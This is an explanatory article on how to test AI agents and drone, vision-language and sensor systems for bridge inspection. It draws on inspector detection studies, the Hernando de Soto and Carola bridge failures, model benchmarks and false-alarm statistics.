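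Crack length is also only a rough guide to danger. Campbell and colleagues point out that a 1-inch crack in a critical weld of a fracture-critical girder can be worse than a 3-inch crack in one of many parallel beams. And the inspectors knew they were looking for cracks. They may well find fewer on an ordinary working day, because most of them had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers and wouldn't be expecting any.

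The curve applies to only one way of inspecting. When 11 of the inspectors looked at the frame from the ground, as they might in a routine inspection, they found 4% of the cracks, some of which were not visible from there. On unpainted weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, they found 11% even at close range. The 11% figure is probably too low for real bridges, because rust had grown over the cracks and no traffic kept them open.

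The journal version of the study, *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking in Steel Bridges* (2020), offers the results as a benchmark for visual inspection under controlled conditions. Software can also have a probability of detection curve, and Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues (2023) address automatic inspection in *Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges*.

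### Helping an inspector and beating one

If inspectors miss a third of the cracks, they could clearly use help, but that does not show that an agent would do better than them or even add anything to their work.

Suppose an inspector finds 65 of 100 cracks and an agent working from photographs finds 50. If the agent is equally likely to find the cracks the inspector found and the ones the inspector missed, together they find about 82. If the agent's 50 are all among the inspector's 65, together they find only 65. An agent that finds fewer cracks than the inspector can therefore be more useful as a second check than one that finds just as many but finds the same ones. For an owner who wants an agent to assist inspectors, the relevant measure is the share of the cracks missed by inspectors that the agent finds.

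To justify replacing inspectors with an agent, testers must compare both on the same cracks and count false alarms, because any agent can find more cracks by reporting every scratch. The result also depends on which inspectors the agent is compared with. A drone system that found 30% of the Purdue cracks would beat inspectors on the ground, who found 4%, but it would find fewer than half as many as inspectors in a lift. An owner could reasonably add it to routine inspections, but using it in place of a hands-on inspection would miss more cracks.

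### The Hernando de Soto Bridge

On a real bridge, inspectors can miss a crack much longer than any in the Purdue test. The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. Its two main spans, each 900 feet long, hang from arches whose ends push outwards. Steel box girders along the sides of the deck tie the ends of each arch together, like the string of a bow. If one of these ties broke completely, engineers would expect the span to fall.

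On 11 May 2021, inspectors from Michael Baker International were checking the cables that hang from the arches of the I-40 Mississippi River bridge when they saw that one of the ties had partly fractured. One of them called 911, and the authorities closed the bridge within hours. It stayed closed until 2 August, and *I-40 Mississippi River Bridge* (Tudor, 2022) puts the cost at $10 million. Lorie Tudor was the director of the Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT), which was responsible for inspecting the bridge and has since chosen Dynamic Infrastructure's platform for a pilot.

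Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, traced the fracture to the factory. Workers had repaired a weld in the tie before the bridge opened in about 1973, and hydrogen trapped in the repairs had caused two cracks, nearly 7 and 8 inches long, on the inside of the box. They stayed the same size for years. Then the steel fractured in three stages:

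1. A fracture spread from the lower crack and stopped about 3/16 of an inch short of the outer face, so nobody could see it from outside.
2. A second fracture broke through to the outer face. By then it had severed roughly 25 inches of a side plate 32 inches high.
3. At some time after May 2019, the fracture cut through the rest of the side plate and into the top of the box.

By the end, the bridge's own weight was stressing the remaining steel to about 88,000 pounds per square inch, up from about 40,000 before the fracture. The steel would start to stretch permanently at about 110,000. The investigators found no sign of metal fatigue. They think cold weather and heavy traffic together probably set off the fractures, but they could not identify the exact loads.

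People had several chances to catch the problem. In 1982 a contractor tested this weld with ultrasound and recorded a one-inch flaw as harmless slag (a by-product of welding). Investigators later found it was a tiny crack. The contractor also missed two large cracks a few inches away. According to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022), Tennessee's head of structures thinks the repair had made the weld unusually wide and the contractor didn't test far enough across it, though he could not be sure.

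The 1982 test did further harm by leading Arkansas and Tennessee to skip a later check. In 2011, FHWA advised states to check welds in ties made of this type of steel unless they had already done so, and the two states had the 1982 test on file.

The second fracture was probably visible by 2016, when a kayaker on the river photographed what looks like a crack. The authorities have not verified a similar photograph from 2014. In May 2019 a Michael Baker drone filmed the crack during an inspection of the cables, and apparently nobody noticed it in the video. ARDOT's own team did hands-on inspections in September 2019 and September 2020. Monty Frazier, who led both, reported no problems with the ties, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*.

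ARDOT fired Frazier within a week of the closure, saying he had failed to carry out his responsibilities. Frazier blamed safety problems with the inspection equipment. Either way, one careless inspector is not a sufficient explanation. Tudor said nobody else had looked at that tie between 2016 and 2020, but UALR Public Radio found that another inspector examined it in 2018. ARDOT also did not interview the people who inspected the bridge in 2014 and 2015.

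The official reviews also addressed problems beyond Frazier. ARDOT's internal report called for new management and a reorganization of the unit that inspects large bridges, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*. WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that federal assessors recommended a more qualified programme manager and better quality control and inspection procedures. Two senior engineers retired. In December 2021, FHWA told states to test similar bridges with ultrasound.

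ARDOT now sends a licensed professional engineer to inspections of major bridges. An engineer might have connected this bridge with the known weld problems on other bridges. The 2001 study gives some reason to doubt this, since a licence made almost no difference to the ratings inspectors gave, but that result concerns routine ratings, not the search for cracks on a bridge with a known weakness.

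The case is a good argument for an agent that searches every frame of existing videos for cracks, including in parts that nobody asked about, because the evidence was in a video shot for another purpose. The agent would still have to recognize the crack, which depends on how well it reads images. An agent that read only the documents would probably have made things worse. It would have found an acceptable ultrasonic test result and years of inspections with no reported problem, and it could have written a well-sourced and reassuring summary.

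### Errors that repeat across a network

At Memphis, different people missed the same crack, but human errors often differ enough to cancel out. In the 2001 study, for example, teams dragged chains over a concrete deck and listened for the hollow sound of concrete that had split beneath the surface. The researchers' careful survey found such damage in 19% of the deck, and only five of 22 teams came within five percentage points of that. FHWA then overlaid 20 of the teams' maps. The areas marked as damaged by at least one team covered 69% of the deck. The areas marked by five or more teams covered 21% and matched the researchers' map fairly well.

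The researchers chose the cut-off of five because it gave about the right area, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The teams also could not mark the deck as they went, which probably shifted some of their outlines. Even so, combining the teams' poor maps produced a much better one, because the teams had made different mistakes.

All 30 inspectors at Purdue missed the same three cracks, one of them 3¼ inches long. If each inspector had an independent 73% chance of finding a crack of that length, it would be practically impossible for all 30 to miss it. Something about that crack or its position must have made it hard for everyone to see.

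Repeatedly missing the same cracks is likely to be much more common with a single model. Suppose 100 bridges each have a crack, and inspectors find 65% of them. If a different inspector visits each bridge the next time, and the misses are independent, only about 12 cracks remain undetected after both rounds. A model that misses 35 cracks because of how they look in photographs will probably miss most of them again. If all 100 bridges have the same kind of weld, and the model can't recognize cracks in it, it may miss every one, even if it detected an average of 65% of cracks in tests on mixed types.

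A second model may not solve this, because language models from two different companies missed the same surface load in the tunnel test by Duangsano and colleagues. An owner should therefore ask for separate results for each type of structural detail, and keep sending different people to inspect the members whose failure could bring down a bridge.

Repeated errors are at least easier to trace. When ARDOT learned that one inspector had missed a crack, it could not easily tell what else he had missed. If an owner discovers that a model overlooks cracks in a certain type of weld, staff can list every bridge with that weld, correct the model and run it again on the stored photographs.

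## Testing what the agent sees in drone photographs

An agent that searches photographs can find a crack only if the drone photographed it. The drone has to fly the right route, cover the surface and take a sharp picture. The software then has to detect the crack, measure it, place it on the right part of the bridge and describe it correctly. Errors at each step compound. If the drone photographs 90% of a bridge's cracks, 90% of those pictures are sharp enough to use, and the detector finds 80% of the cracks in them, the agent finds about 65% of the cracks. If a supplier quotes only the 80%, the owner should also ask about the other steps.

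### Flying the route

*A LLM-informed multi-agent AI system for drone-based visual inspection for infrastructure* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the fuller drone agents, built by a team led from Cardiff University. Its five parts are named roughly for their jobs: Router, PathPlanner, Controller, Perceptioner and Retriever. The system turns photographs into a cloud of labelled points in space, then simplifies it into a network of components and the relations between them. The agent can use this network to find a requested component and identify what surrounds it.

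Liu and colleagues tested the system in simulations and laboratory experiments and concluded that it can automate inspection workflows. They call it an early step and note that the commercial language models it relies on cause some delay and are not adapted to the task. At a real bridge, a drone must also deal with gusts of wind, deep shadow and weak GPS reception under the deck.

In the team's earlier version, built on ChatGPT-3.5, an engineer asked the model to inspect a component and mark the corrosion. The model restated the goal, broke it into tasks and wrote code that called ready-made functions for flying, photographing and analysing. Before the code ran, the model prompted the engineer to confirm details such as the distance from the target. For the laboratory test described in *LLM-informed drone visual inspection for civil infrastructure*, Liu, Chai and colleagues flew an 80-gram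 drone around four concrete columns on a table 160 cm square. The drone had no GPS or distance sensor, so the researchers supplied the position of every object in advance. They took 100 photographs and published pictures of the detected cracks, but no accuracy figures.

Leaving the geometry to ordinary route-planning software is sensible, because general models have been poor at it. *MM-UAVBench* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about scenes filmed by low-flying drones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 26% and 49% on three kinds of planning question, while people scored between 78% and 86%. Guessing would score about 25%. Newer models probably do better, but a route error can also come from an outdated drawing or a gust of wind. *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (2025) therefore adds an evaluation after every action,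 so that the agent can correct itself before it continues.

Ohio's transportation department already uses self-flying drones on bridges statewide, with more than 40 deployments, according to TechTarget's *AI drones undertake high-risk jobs along the supply chain*. They reduce the need for $800,000 lift trucks and for people to work at height, but the article gives no figures for the defects that the drones found or missed.

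### Surfaces the drone did not photograph

A missing photograph is easy to overlook because a report normally contains only the photographs that were taken. A photograph may be missing because the drone's route stopped short, a beam hid a bearing, or the camera could not tilt far enough to see the underside of the deck. Some surfaces cannot be photographed from outside at all, such as the inside of the steel box where the first cracks in the Hernando de Soto Bridge were.

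Software can check coverage by using the camera's position and direction to work out which parts of a 3D model each photograph shows. An owner can also test coverage directly by having inspectors fix small numbered targets to the bridge before the flight, including some behind bearings and high under the deck, without telling the people who plan the route. Afterwards, the inspectors count how many numbers they can read in the photographs.

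If the agent did not see a surface, it must record that surface as unseen, never as sound. Suppose 5% of the welds on a bridge are cracked, and the detector finds 80% of the cracks in clear photographs. Among the welds with a clear photograph and no reported crack, about 1% are still cracked, compared with 5% of the welds without a clear photograph. If the agent records both groups as sound, the owner can't tell which welds need a visit. Bridge management software would also treat the unseen areas as in good condition when it forecasts repairs.

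A blurred or badly lit photograph should also count as unseen. Yasuno (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, used up to 4,000 photographs of Japanese bridges to train a model that reads images and text, then tested it on 800 other photographs. Fixed rules convert the model's description of the damage into a repair-priority score, but the system returns no score when the description fails a quality check. About 12.5% of the test descriptions were low quality.

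This is a good default, but the check examines features of the model's text, such as its length and repeated phrases, not the photograph. A fluent description of a blurred photograph could pass, so the system should also measure each photograph's sharpness before passing it to the model.

### Naming a defect and finding it

General vision-language models, which accept pictures and text, are fairly good at naming the kinds of damage in a photograph but much worse at locating it. For *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,488 images of damaged building facades with 4,527 labelled defects, and tested the models on 487 of the images. Cracks, rust stains and spalling (concrete breaking off the surface) occur on both facades and bridges. In the table, precision is the share of a model's reports that were right, and recall is the share of the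 labelled defects or defect types that it reported.

| Model | Naming defect types: precision | Naming defect types: recall | Locating defects: precision | Locating defects: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 93% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63% | 91% | 21% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 88% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 74% | 98% | 15% | 4% |

These models missed few types of damage, but between a quarter and two-fifths of the types they named were not in the labels. Their counts of each type of defect were typically off by about one. Qwen was the best of the four at naming damage but the worst at locating it. An agent that reports "cracking and rust staining" on a wall may therefore name the damage correctly but send a repair crew to the wrong spot.

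Real flights are likely to be harder than this test, because Zhong and colleagues removed blurred images beforehand. They also drew the test images from four categories of defect, so the scores do not measure how often a model would report damage on an undamaged surface, which is what most photographs of a sound bridge show.

Yuan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CivilBench*, put 972 questions to 17 models. On questions about what an image shows, such as the amount of damage, its pattern or the material, the models averaged 48%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 60%. Guessing among the four choices would score 25%. The same models averaged 81% on questions about hazards, causes and repairs, though Yuan and colleagues think the models could answer some of these from general knowledge. This gap is a problem for owners, because a model can give sensible advice about damage that it has misread.

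Detectors trained for a single visual task usually locate small defects better than vision-language models do. *InspectVLM* (Wallace, Corley and Lwowski, 2025) trained a small vision-language model on 292,341 drone images of wind turbines, roofs and solar farms. The model found 20% of the fine cracks in turbine surfaces, compared with 44% for a conventional detector, and 16.5% of its reports were correct, compared with 46% for the detector. Sometimes it reported cracks that did not exist. In other cases, it drew a box that contained the crack but covered too much of the picture to be useful to a repair crew.

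But when the task was only to decide whether an image showed any damage, the vision-language model flagged about 90% of the damaged images and the conventional classifier flagged 59%. An agent could use a general model to pick out suspicious photographs and a specialised detector to locate the defects in them. The first step would still miss about one damaged image in ten, so someone should check a sample of the images the agent discards.

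Many models shrink a picture before they analyse it, which is part of the difficulty. Malikussaid and Gohar (2026), in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, found that a specialised detector caught 85% of small defects on turbine blades, while GPT-4V, a 2023 model that reduced each image from 640 pixels across to 336, caught 22%. The comparison was a little unfair because the detector had learned four categories, including dirt and painted markings, whereas the researchers simply asked GPT-4V to list all defects. A person given the same instruction might well leave out the markings.

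### Rating a whole bridge from its photographs

A condition rating requires evidence from many photographs. *BridgeEQA* (Varghese, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,200 questions about 9,586 photographs from inspection reports on 200 Vermont bridges, and uses half of the questions for testing. Another language model judged the answers, and the best system scored 0.648 out of 1 for correctness. That system worked from a map of the photographs and chose which ones to open. The model it used scored 0.576 when it received all the photographs at once.

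The system also had to cite photographs to support each answer. For most of the wrong ratings, it cited photographs that were irrelevant or did not exist. An owner can therefore screen ratings by checking their citations. Ordinary code can confirm that a cited photograph exists, and an inspector can quickly see whether it shows the right component.

The benchmark is easier than an inspection in two ways. Varghese and colleagues left out reports with fewer than 20 photographs, which often missed important components. Some questions also identify the damage for the model. One mentions the cracks in the asphalt before asking about the damage below and the rating.

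In a side test on bridges with fewer than 30 photographs, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B matched the inspector's condition rating exactly only 9% of the time, but came within one point 82% of the time. The 82% figure is weak evidence that the model rates bridges much as an inspector does, because a program that always answered 6 would be within one point of every component rated 5, 6 or 7, the most common ratings in the data. Testers should report this program's score on the same bridges and give separate results for components rated 4 or below.

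### Measuring a crack

The size of a crack in a photograph depends on how much of the surface each pixel covers:

width of surface per pixel = width of a sensor pixel × distance ÷ focal length of the lens

Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, photographed the same 1.5 mm crack from eleven distances with a phone and measured it with their software. Five of the results were:

| Distance | Surface per pixel | Measured width |
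|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.051 mm | 1.50 mm |
| 30 cm | 0.076 mm | 1.52 mm |
| 40 cm | 0.101 mm | 2.02 mm |
| 60 cm | 0.152 mm | 3.39 mm |
| 120 cm | 0.303 mm | 6.06 mm |

At 120 cm, the crack was still about five pixels wide, but the software drew it about 20 pixels wide. It also broke the crack into four pieces and missed part of its length. The same fourfold error would turn a 0.4 mm crack, classified as fine in American guidance, into a 1.6 mm crack, classified as wide. Nothing in the output would look wrong, so the agent should store the distance and lens setting with every measurement.

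Rostami and colleagues recommend an image resolution of 0.08 mm per pixel or finer. Under those conditions, their measurements at 41 places on other cracks differed from caliper readings by 7.3% on average. The narrowest of these places was 0.5 mm wide, so the test does not cover hairline cracks.

A drone should not fly 30 cm from a bridge, but a lens with four times the focal length gives the same detail from 1.2 metres. The larger problem is the number of photographs. At 0.08 mm per pixel, a 6,000 by 4,000 pixel camera covers only 48 by 32 cm. A deck 270 feet long and 40 feet wide would need about 6,500 photographs with no overlap, and four times as many if each overlapped its neighbours by half in both directions. It is probably more practical to photograph the whole bridge at a coarser scale, then return for close-ups of the cracks and the critical members. The first flight alone can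 rule out only large visible cracks.

Some severity scores also change with the framing. The score that Rostami and colleagues propose combines the width of the widest crack with the share of the picture that the cracks spread across. If the camera moves back, the same cracks fill less of the picture and the score falls, even if the measured width stays the same. An owner who wants to compare scores from year to year needs the same framing each time.

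### Placing and describing the defect

A correct crack measurement is of little use if the agent assigns the crack to the wrong beam. On a bridge with nine similar lines of beams, a close-up of the fourth looks much like a close-up of the fifth. A tester can check for this error by sending an inspector to look for the defect at the reported position.

Malikussaid and Gohar reduce invented locations by having ordinary code pass the detector's coordinates to the language model that writes the report. This cut the rate of invented statements in the reports by 29 percentage points. But their code divides each picture into nine areas and labels the top left as the blade's leading edge, which is right only if the camera is always the same way up. A drone agent for bridges needs to work out each detection's position from the drone's location and a model of the structure instead.

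The description can introduce errors, such as a rust stain that is not in the picture. A second model can catch some of them. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) reports a model trained to flag invented words in descriptions of aerial images. It caught 77% of the invented words, and 82% of the words it flagged were invented. It did better than general models without this training. Because some errors still get through, the reviewer should see the photograph next to the text when a defect is serious.

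### A device that does one thing

Seoul's facilities corporation has taken a much narrower approach. In November 2026 it announced a device that lets an inspector standing on the ground strike the underside of a bridge deck. Software analyses the sound and estimates how likely it is that the concrete has deteriorated. In tests on two bridges, the results agreed with conventional detailed inspections at 106 of 107 points, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul turns to AI to spot falling concrete risks on bridges, overpasses*.

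This device is far easier to test than a general agent because it makes only one judgment at each point. It also spares workers a risky job at height. But the 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the points were sound, which The Korea Times does not report. If 100 of the 107 points were sound, a broken device that labelled every point sound would still reach 93% agreement. If the real device's one disagreement was a missed defect, it would have found six of the seven damaged points, or 86%. If all 107 points were damaged, the test would not measure false alarms.

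The corporation should publish four counts: damaged points that the device flagged, damaged points that it missed, sound points that it cleared and sound points that it flagged. It should also cut a few cores, because inspectors who listen for damaged concrete often disagree. (The next section deals with finding damage hidden inside concrete.)

### How many defects a test needs

A detector with a true detection rate of 90% would find 29 defects in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Finding 29 out of 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding 28 out of 28 is not quite enough, because the probability is 5.2%. If the detector misses one defect, the tester needs 46 defects in total to support the same claim.

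If the agent misses none of the n defects in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. This approximation comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the miss rate p when n is large. To support a miss rate below 1%, the tester needs about 300 defects and no misses.

The turbine test by Malikussaid and Gohar included 13 cases of one rare defect. Even if a detector found all 13, we could conclude only that its detection rate for that defect was above about 79%.

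The rule assumes that the defects are independent and resemble those found in service, so 29 photographs of the same crack count as one crack. An owner who wants to support 90% detection for each of five types of weld needs at least 29 cracks of each type, or 145 in all. The cracks should be near the smallest size that matters. Few owners have that many known cracks, so many would have to be test pieces like those in the Purdue study.

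The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 photographs of sound concrete, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%. On a deck that needs 6,500 photographs, it could still raise up to 65.

### Testing on other bridges

Drone photographs overlap, so the same crack often appears in several of them. If a developer divides the photographs at random, one view of a crack may go into the training set and another into the test set. The detector can then score well by recognising that patch of concrete. The developer should instead reserve whole bridges for the test set.

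The test photographs should also vary in weather, lighting and camera. Wet concrete is darker, low sun makes shadows that look like cracks, and another camera changes the colour and sharpness. *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025), a review that includes its own tests, found that detectors had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of images and improved substantially after training on many examples of them. But new images are not always harder. Rostami and colleagues' detector scored 62% on the test portion of its own collection and between 67% and 74% on three collections not used in its training, on a measure that combines precision and recall for individual pixels. The difficulty of the images can matter as much as their novelty, so a published score is a poor guide to results on a particular owner's bridges.

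The surroundings can cause errors as well. In *CERBERUS* (2025), a set of test scenes for crack detectors, one detector found every crack on simple walls, but in a more complicated underpass it missed some cracks and reported ordinary seams as cracks. On real walls, it also marked graffiti as a crack, with high confidence. A test for a city's bridges should therefore include graffiti, joints, cables, plants and water stains, on both sound and damaged concrete.

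## Testing how the agent handles sensor data and alarms

Sensors can respond to changes inside a bridge that photographs don't show. An agent reading their data has to work out whether a change in the readings comes from damage, weather, traffic or a broken sensor.

### What the sensors measure

Vibration sensors record how a bridge shakes under traffic and wind. Software uses the recordings to calculate the bridge's natural frequencies, which fall when it loses stiffness. A strain gauge measures how much a short length of steel or concrete stretches, and a tiltmeter measures the rotation of a pier or deck. Acoustic sensors pick up the sound of a steel wire snapping inside concrete. Comparing the radar waves reflected from a structure on successive satellite passes, usually several days apart, can reveal movements of a few millimetres.

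Weather affects most of these measurements. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so a 30-metre beam grows by about 7 mm when it warms by 20 degrees. Sunshine on one side of a pier tilts it slightly. Traffic also adds weight and strain. The 2022 paper *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* notes that temperature often changes a bridge's vibration more than significant damage does, and that a system that ignores this can lead to bad maintenance decisions.

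### The Z24 bridge

The best-known test of this problem took place on the Z24, a concrete highway bridge in Switzerland with a main span of 30 metres. The bridge had no known structural problems, but it was due to be demolished in 1998 to make room for a new railway. Researchers monitored it for most of a year, then damaged it in stages before the demolition.

Researchers lowered one pier of a concrete highway bridge, broke concrete off the surface, and finally cut some of the tendons, the bundles of stretched steel wire that hold the concrete in compression. Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, list the bridge's frequencies after each stage. The table shows two of the six they tracked.

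| Stage | First frequency (Hz) | Fifth frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any damage | 3.88 | 12.70 |
| Pier lowered by 20 mm | 3.87 | 12.83 |
| Pier lowered by 40 mm | 3.86 | 12.46 |
| Pier lowered by 80 mm | 3.76 | 12.17 |
| Pier lowered by 95 mm | 3.69 | 12.12 |
| Just before the tendons were cut | 3.84 | 11.70 |
| After the last tendons were cut | 3.83 | 11.71 |

Lowering the pier by 95 mm reduced the first frequency by 4.9%. Gowdridge, Dervilis and Worden (2022) report in *On the application of topological data analysis* that temperature changed the bridge's frequencies by about 30%, while damage changed them by about 7%. The air temperature ranged from −9°C to 36°C during the monitoring. An alarm that went off whenever a frequency fell by 5% would mostly have been responding to changes in temperature.

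Cutting the tendons hardly changed either frequency, although tendons are essential to the strength of this kind of bridge. Brincker and colleagues point out that vibration depends directly on stiffness, not on strength. So an agent that reports "no change in natural frequency" has not shown that the tendons are intact.

Software can remove much of the weather's effect by learning how a healthy bridge's frequencies vary with temperature. Peeters (2001) suspected damage at the Z24 only when a frequency fell outside the range expected for that temperature. Suppose a bridge normally vibrates at 4.1 Hz on a freezing morning and 3.9 Hz on a warm afternoon. A reading of 3.9 Hz should then raise an alarm on a freezing morning but not on a warm afternoon.

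*Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a model of this kind that learned from 1,500 readings from the first eight months. Before the damage, the difference between the predicted and measured values stayed within set limits apart from a few isolated readings. Afterwards it shifted and stayed shifted. Detecting the damage therefore required months of earlier readings from a bridge known to be sound. If an owner installs sensors in May, the agent has no basis for judging a reading in December. The model will also learn any damage already present when the sensors are installed as normal.

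The correction also has to be learned separately for each bridge. The Z24 became stiffer in cold weather, but *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) reports the opposite for the sideways vibration of another overpass, whose frequency rose from 4 Hz in winter to about 5 Hz in summer. This is probably because the season changed how firmly the ground held the ends of the bridge.

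The choice of settings can also affect the number of false alarms. Limongelli and colleagues correctly located the damage from the lowered pier using five vibration patterns. When they added a sixth, they still found the right place but also got two false alarms at the ends of the bridge. An agent that can choose its own settings could use either five or six patterns, so testers should fix the settings in advance or test the agent's choices as well.

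Few owners can damage a bridge to test an agent, but they can place a known weight on it, which lowers its natural frequencies without causing harm. *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes such a test on a concrete bridge, with added masses of up to 2,160 kg. The frequencies changed only slightly, and the change was hard to separate from the effect of the weather, so the data are useful for finding the smallest change an agent can detect.

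### When software repairs the evidence

Sensors fail often, so an agent needs to handle faulty readings. On the Z24 bridge, some of the vibration sensors drifted and a few stopped working. *System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions* (2021) used the Z24 data to test damage detection, but only after researchers had removed the faulty channels by hand. An agent in service would have to do this itself, so a score on hand-cleaned data is probably too high.

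SHM-Agents, the Harbin system that runs monitoring programs on request, goes further and replaces readings it considers faulty. It divides the data into segments, and a neural network checks plots of each segment for anomalies. The system rebuilds any abnormal segment from the data before and after it, then passes the rebuilt version to the next program. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in the data.

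Damage can look like a sensor fault. A snapping wire produces a short spike, a slipping bearing can produce a sudden jump, and a settling pier can produce a slow drift. Faulty sensors also produce all three. If the data-repair program misclassifies the wire's spike as a fault, it will replace the spike with data resembling the quiet minutes on either side, and the damage-detection program will never receive the evidence. The system checks the rebuilt data for anomalies, but passing that check shows only that the data now look normal.

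Bao and colleagues tested the repair program on data they had corrupted by hand, but they report no test with structural damage, so it is unknown whether the program would erase signs of that damage.

A tester could find out by running the Z24 data through the whole system twice, with and without the repair step. If the lowered pier raises an alarm only when the repair step is off, the repairs are hiding damage. Testers should also add simulated damage to the owner's sensor data, including sudden jumps, slow drifts and short bursts, and mix in ordinary sensor faults. They should record how much of the damage survives the repair step and how many of the faults it fixes. As with cracks, testers need 29 independent cases without a miss to support a detection rate of 90%.

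The design can also reduce the risk. The agent should keep the original readings, mark every value it has replaced, and run the damage check on both versions. If the results differ, an engineer should look at them. Comparing neighbouring sensors also helps, because a fault usually affects one sensor while a change in the structure often affects several.

### The Carola Bridge

One of the three parallel decks of the Carola Bridge in Dresden partly collapsed into the Elbe just before 3 a.m. on 11 September 2024. The deck carried trams, cyclists and pedestrians. A tram had recently crossed, but nobody was hurt.

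The City of Dresden's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), the summary of the expert report, attributes the collapse solely to corrosion involving hydrogen, which cracked the high-strength steel wires inside the concrete. The cracks probably started during construction, when some of the wires spent a long time in ducts not yet filled with mortar. Decades of traffic then broke more and more wires. According to Galvanotechnik's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge*, more than two-thirds of the tendons in the roadway slab had at most 20% of their steel intact where the deck failed.

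Engineers had examined the bridge many times and had plenty of data. By early 1993, they estimated that a joint in the river span had sunk by an average of 30 cm. They attributed this to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under a constant load. In 1996 they calculated that if wires failed, visible cracks would give warning before any collapse. Inspectors recorded cracks across the roadway slab in 2000, but they were very narrow and creep could also explain them. From 2004, engineers also measured the gap at the joint. Galvanotechnik describes these measurements as unsuitable, in hindsight, for detecting an approaching failure.

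Temperature changes would have made movement hard to interpret in any case. They moved the joint by as much as 65 mm in a day and a half, while a passing tram pushed it down by up to 12 mm. A radar satellite passing every six or twelve days would have recorded a large scatter from temperature alone.

The cracks stayed narrow partly because the deck contained so much reinforcement and partly because a cross-connection let the neighbouring deck carry some of the load. *Carolabrücke in Dresden* (Marx, 2025) reports many cracks less than 0.2 mm wide and no noticeable change over time in those above the supports. An agent with all these records would have found a consistent explanation, supported by several decades of measurements and calculations, and could easily have repeated it with confidence. An owner can test for this by giving the agent cases of real damage that also have a plausible harmless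 explanation and counting how often it asks for a further test.

Steffen Marx, the engineer who led the investigation, concluded that only acoustic monitoring could have detected the damage, according to TU Dresden's *Expert report on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024). Marx is a partner in an engineering firm that works on monitoring, so other evidence is useful. Acoustic sensors on a bridge in the city of Brandenburg detected 111 wire breaks between June 2020 and May 2021, according to DGZfP (2022), the German society for non-destructive testing. The bridge had closed to traffic in December 2019, so the wires were breaking even without traffic.

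The Carola Bridge had no such system before it collapsed. Dresden's prosecutors said that nobody had planned or ordered acoustic monitoring, and that they had found no evidence of a crime (Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden, *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, 2026).

After the collapse, engineers installed acoustic sensors on the two decks still standing, and these detected more wire breaks. The Maritime Executive's *Slowly-Collapsing Bridge Disrupts River Navigation in Dresden* (2025) reports that one break led the authorities to stop shipping, then to allow it for only two hours a day, with no unnecessary crew on board. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) add that engineers could not show by calculation that the decks met the required safety level, so ships passed under them only while the monitoring was running. The wire breaks, along with test results, led to the decision to demolish both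 decks.

Acoustic monitoring detects only the wires that break after installation. Many of the Carola Bridge's wires had broken during construction or soon after. A system installed in 2020 could have shown that wires were breaking, but not how many were still intact. An agent should therefore never report "no wire breaks recorded" without giving the date recording began.

Saxony identified 19 similar bridges, including one at Bad Schandau, which it closed in November 2024 after inspectors found cracks near the prestressing steel. Engineers then tested it with heavy remote-controlled vehicles and found it stronger than they had feared. It reopened in April 2025 for vehicles up to 7.5 tonnes, with permanent sensors, according to the Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung's *Elbebrücke Bad Schandau* (2025). Caution kept the bridge closed for five months, but closing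 it was probably the right decision given what was known in November.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious damage is rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 bridges once a month, and one of them becomes damaged during the year. The agent detects damage 95% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks of undamaged bridges. Over the year it would raise about 120 false alarms and, counting only the first check after the damage appears, at most one true alarm.

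The agent makes 12,000 checks in the year, and all but one are on sound bridges. With 95% detection and 99% specificity, it raises about 120 false alarms (1% of 11,999) and, most likely, one true one. Any given alarm therefore has about a 0.8% chance of being real (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 120)). A supplier could truthfully advertise those detection and specificity rates, but an engineer would still investigate about 126 false alarms for each real one.

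The calculation is easier to extend using odds. The prior odds that a check involves new damage are 1 to 11,999. An alarm is 95 times as likely on a damaged bridge as on a sound one (95% versus 1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 126.

Suppose every alarm triggers a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. If the second test is also positive, the odds of damage rise by another factor of 95, to about 3 to 4, which is a 43% chance. Only about one of the 120 false alarms remains after the second test, but requiring both tests to be positive lowers the share of real damage detected from 95% to 90%.

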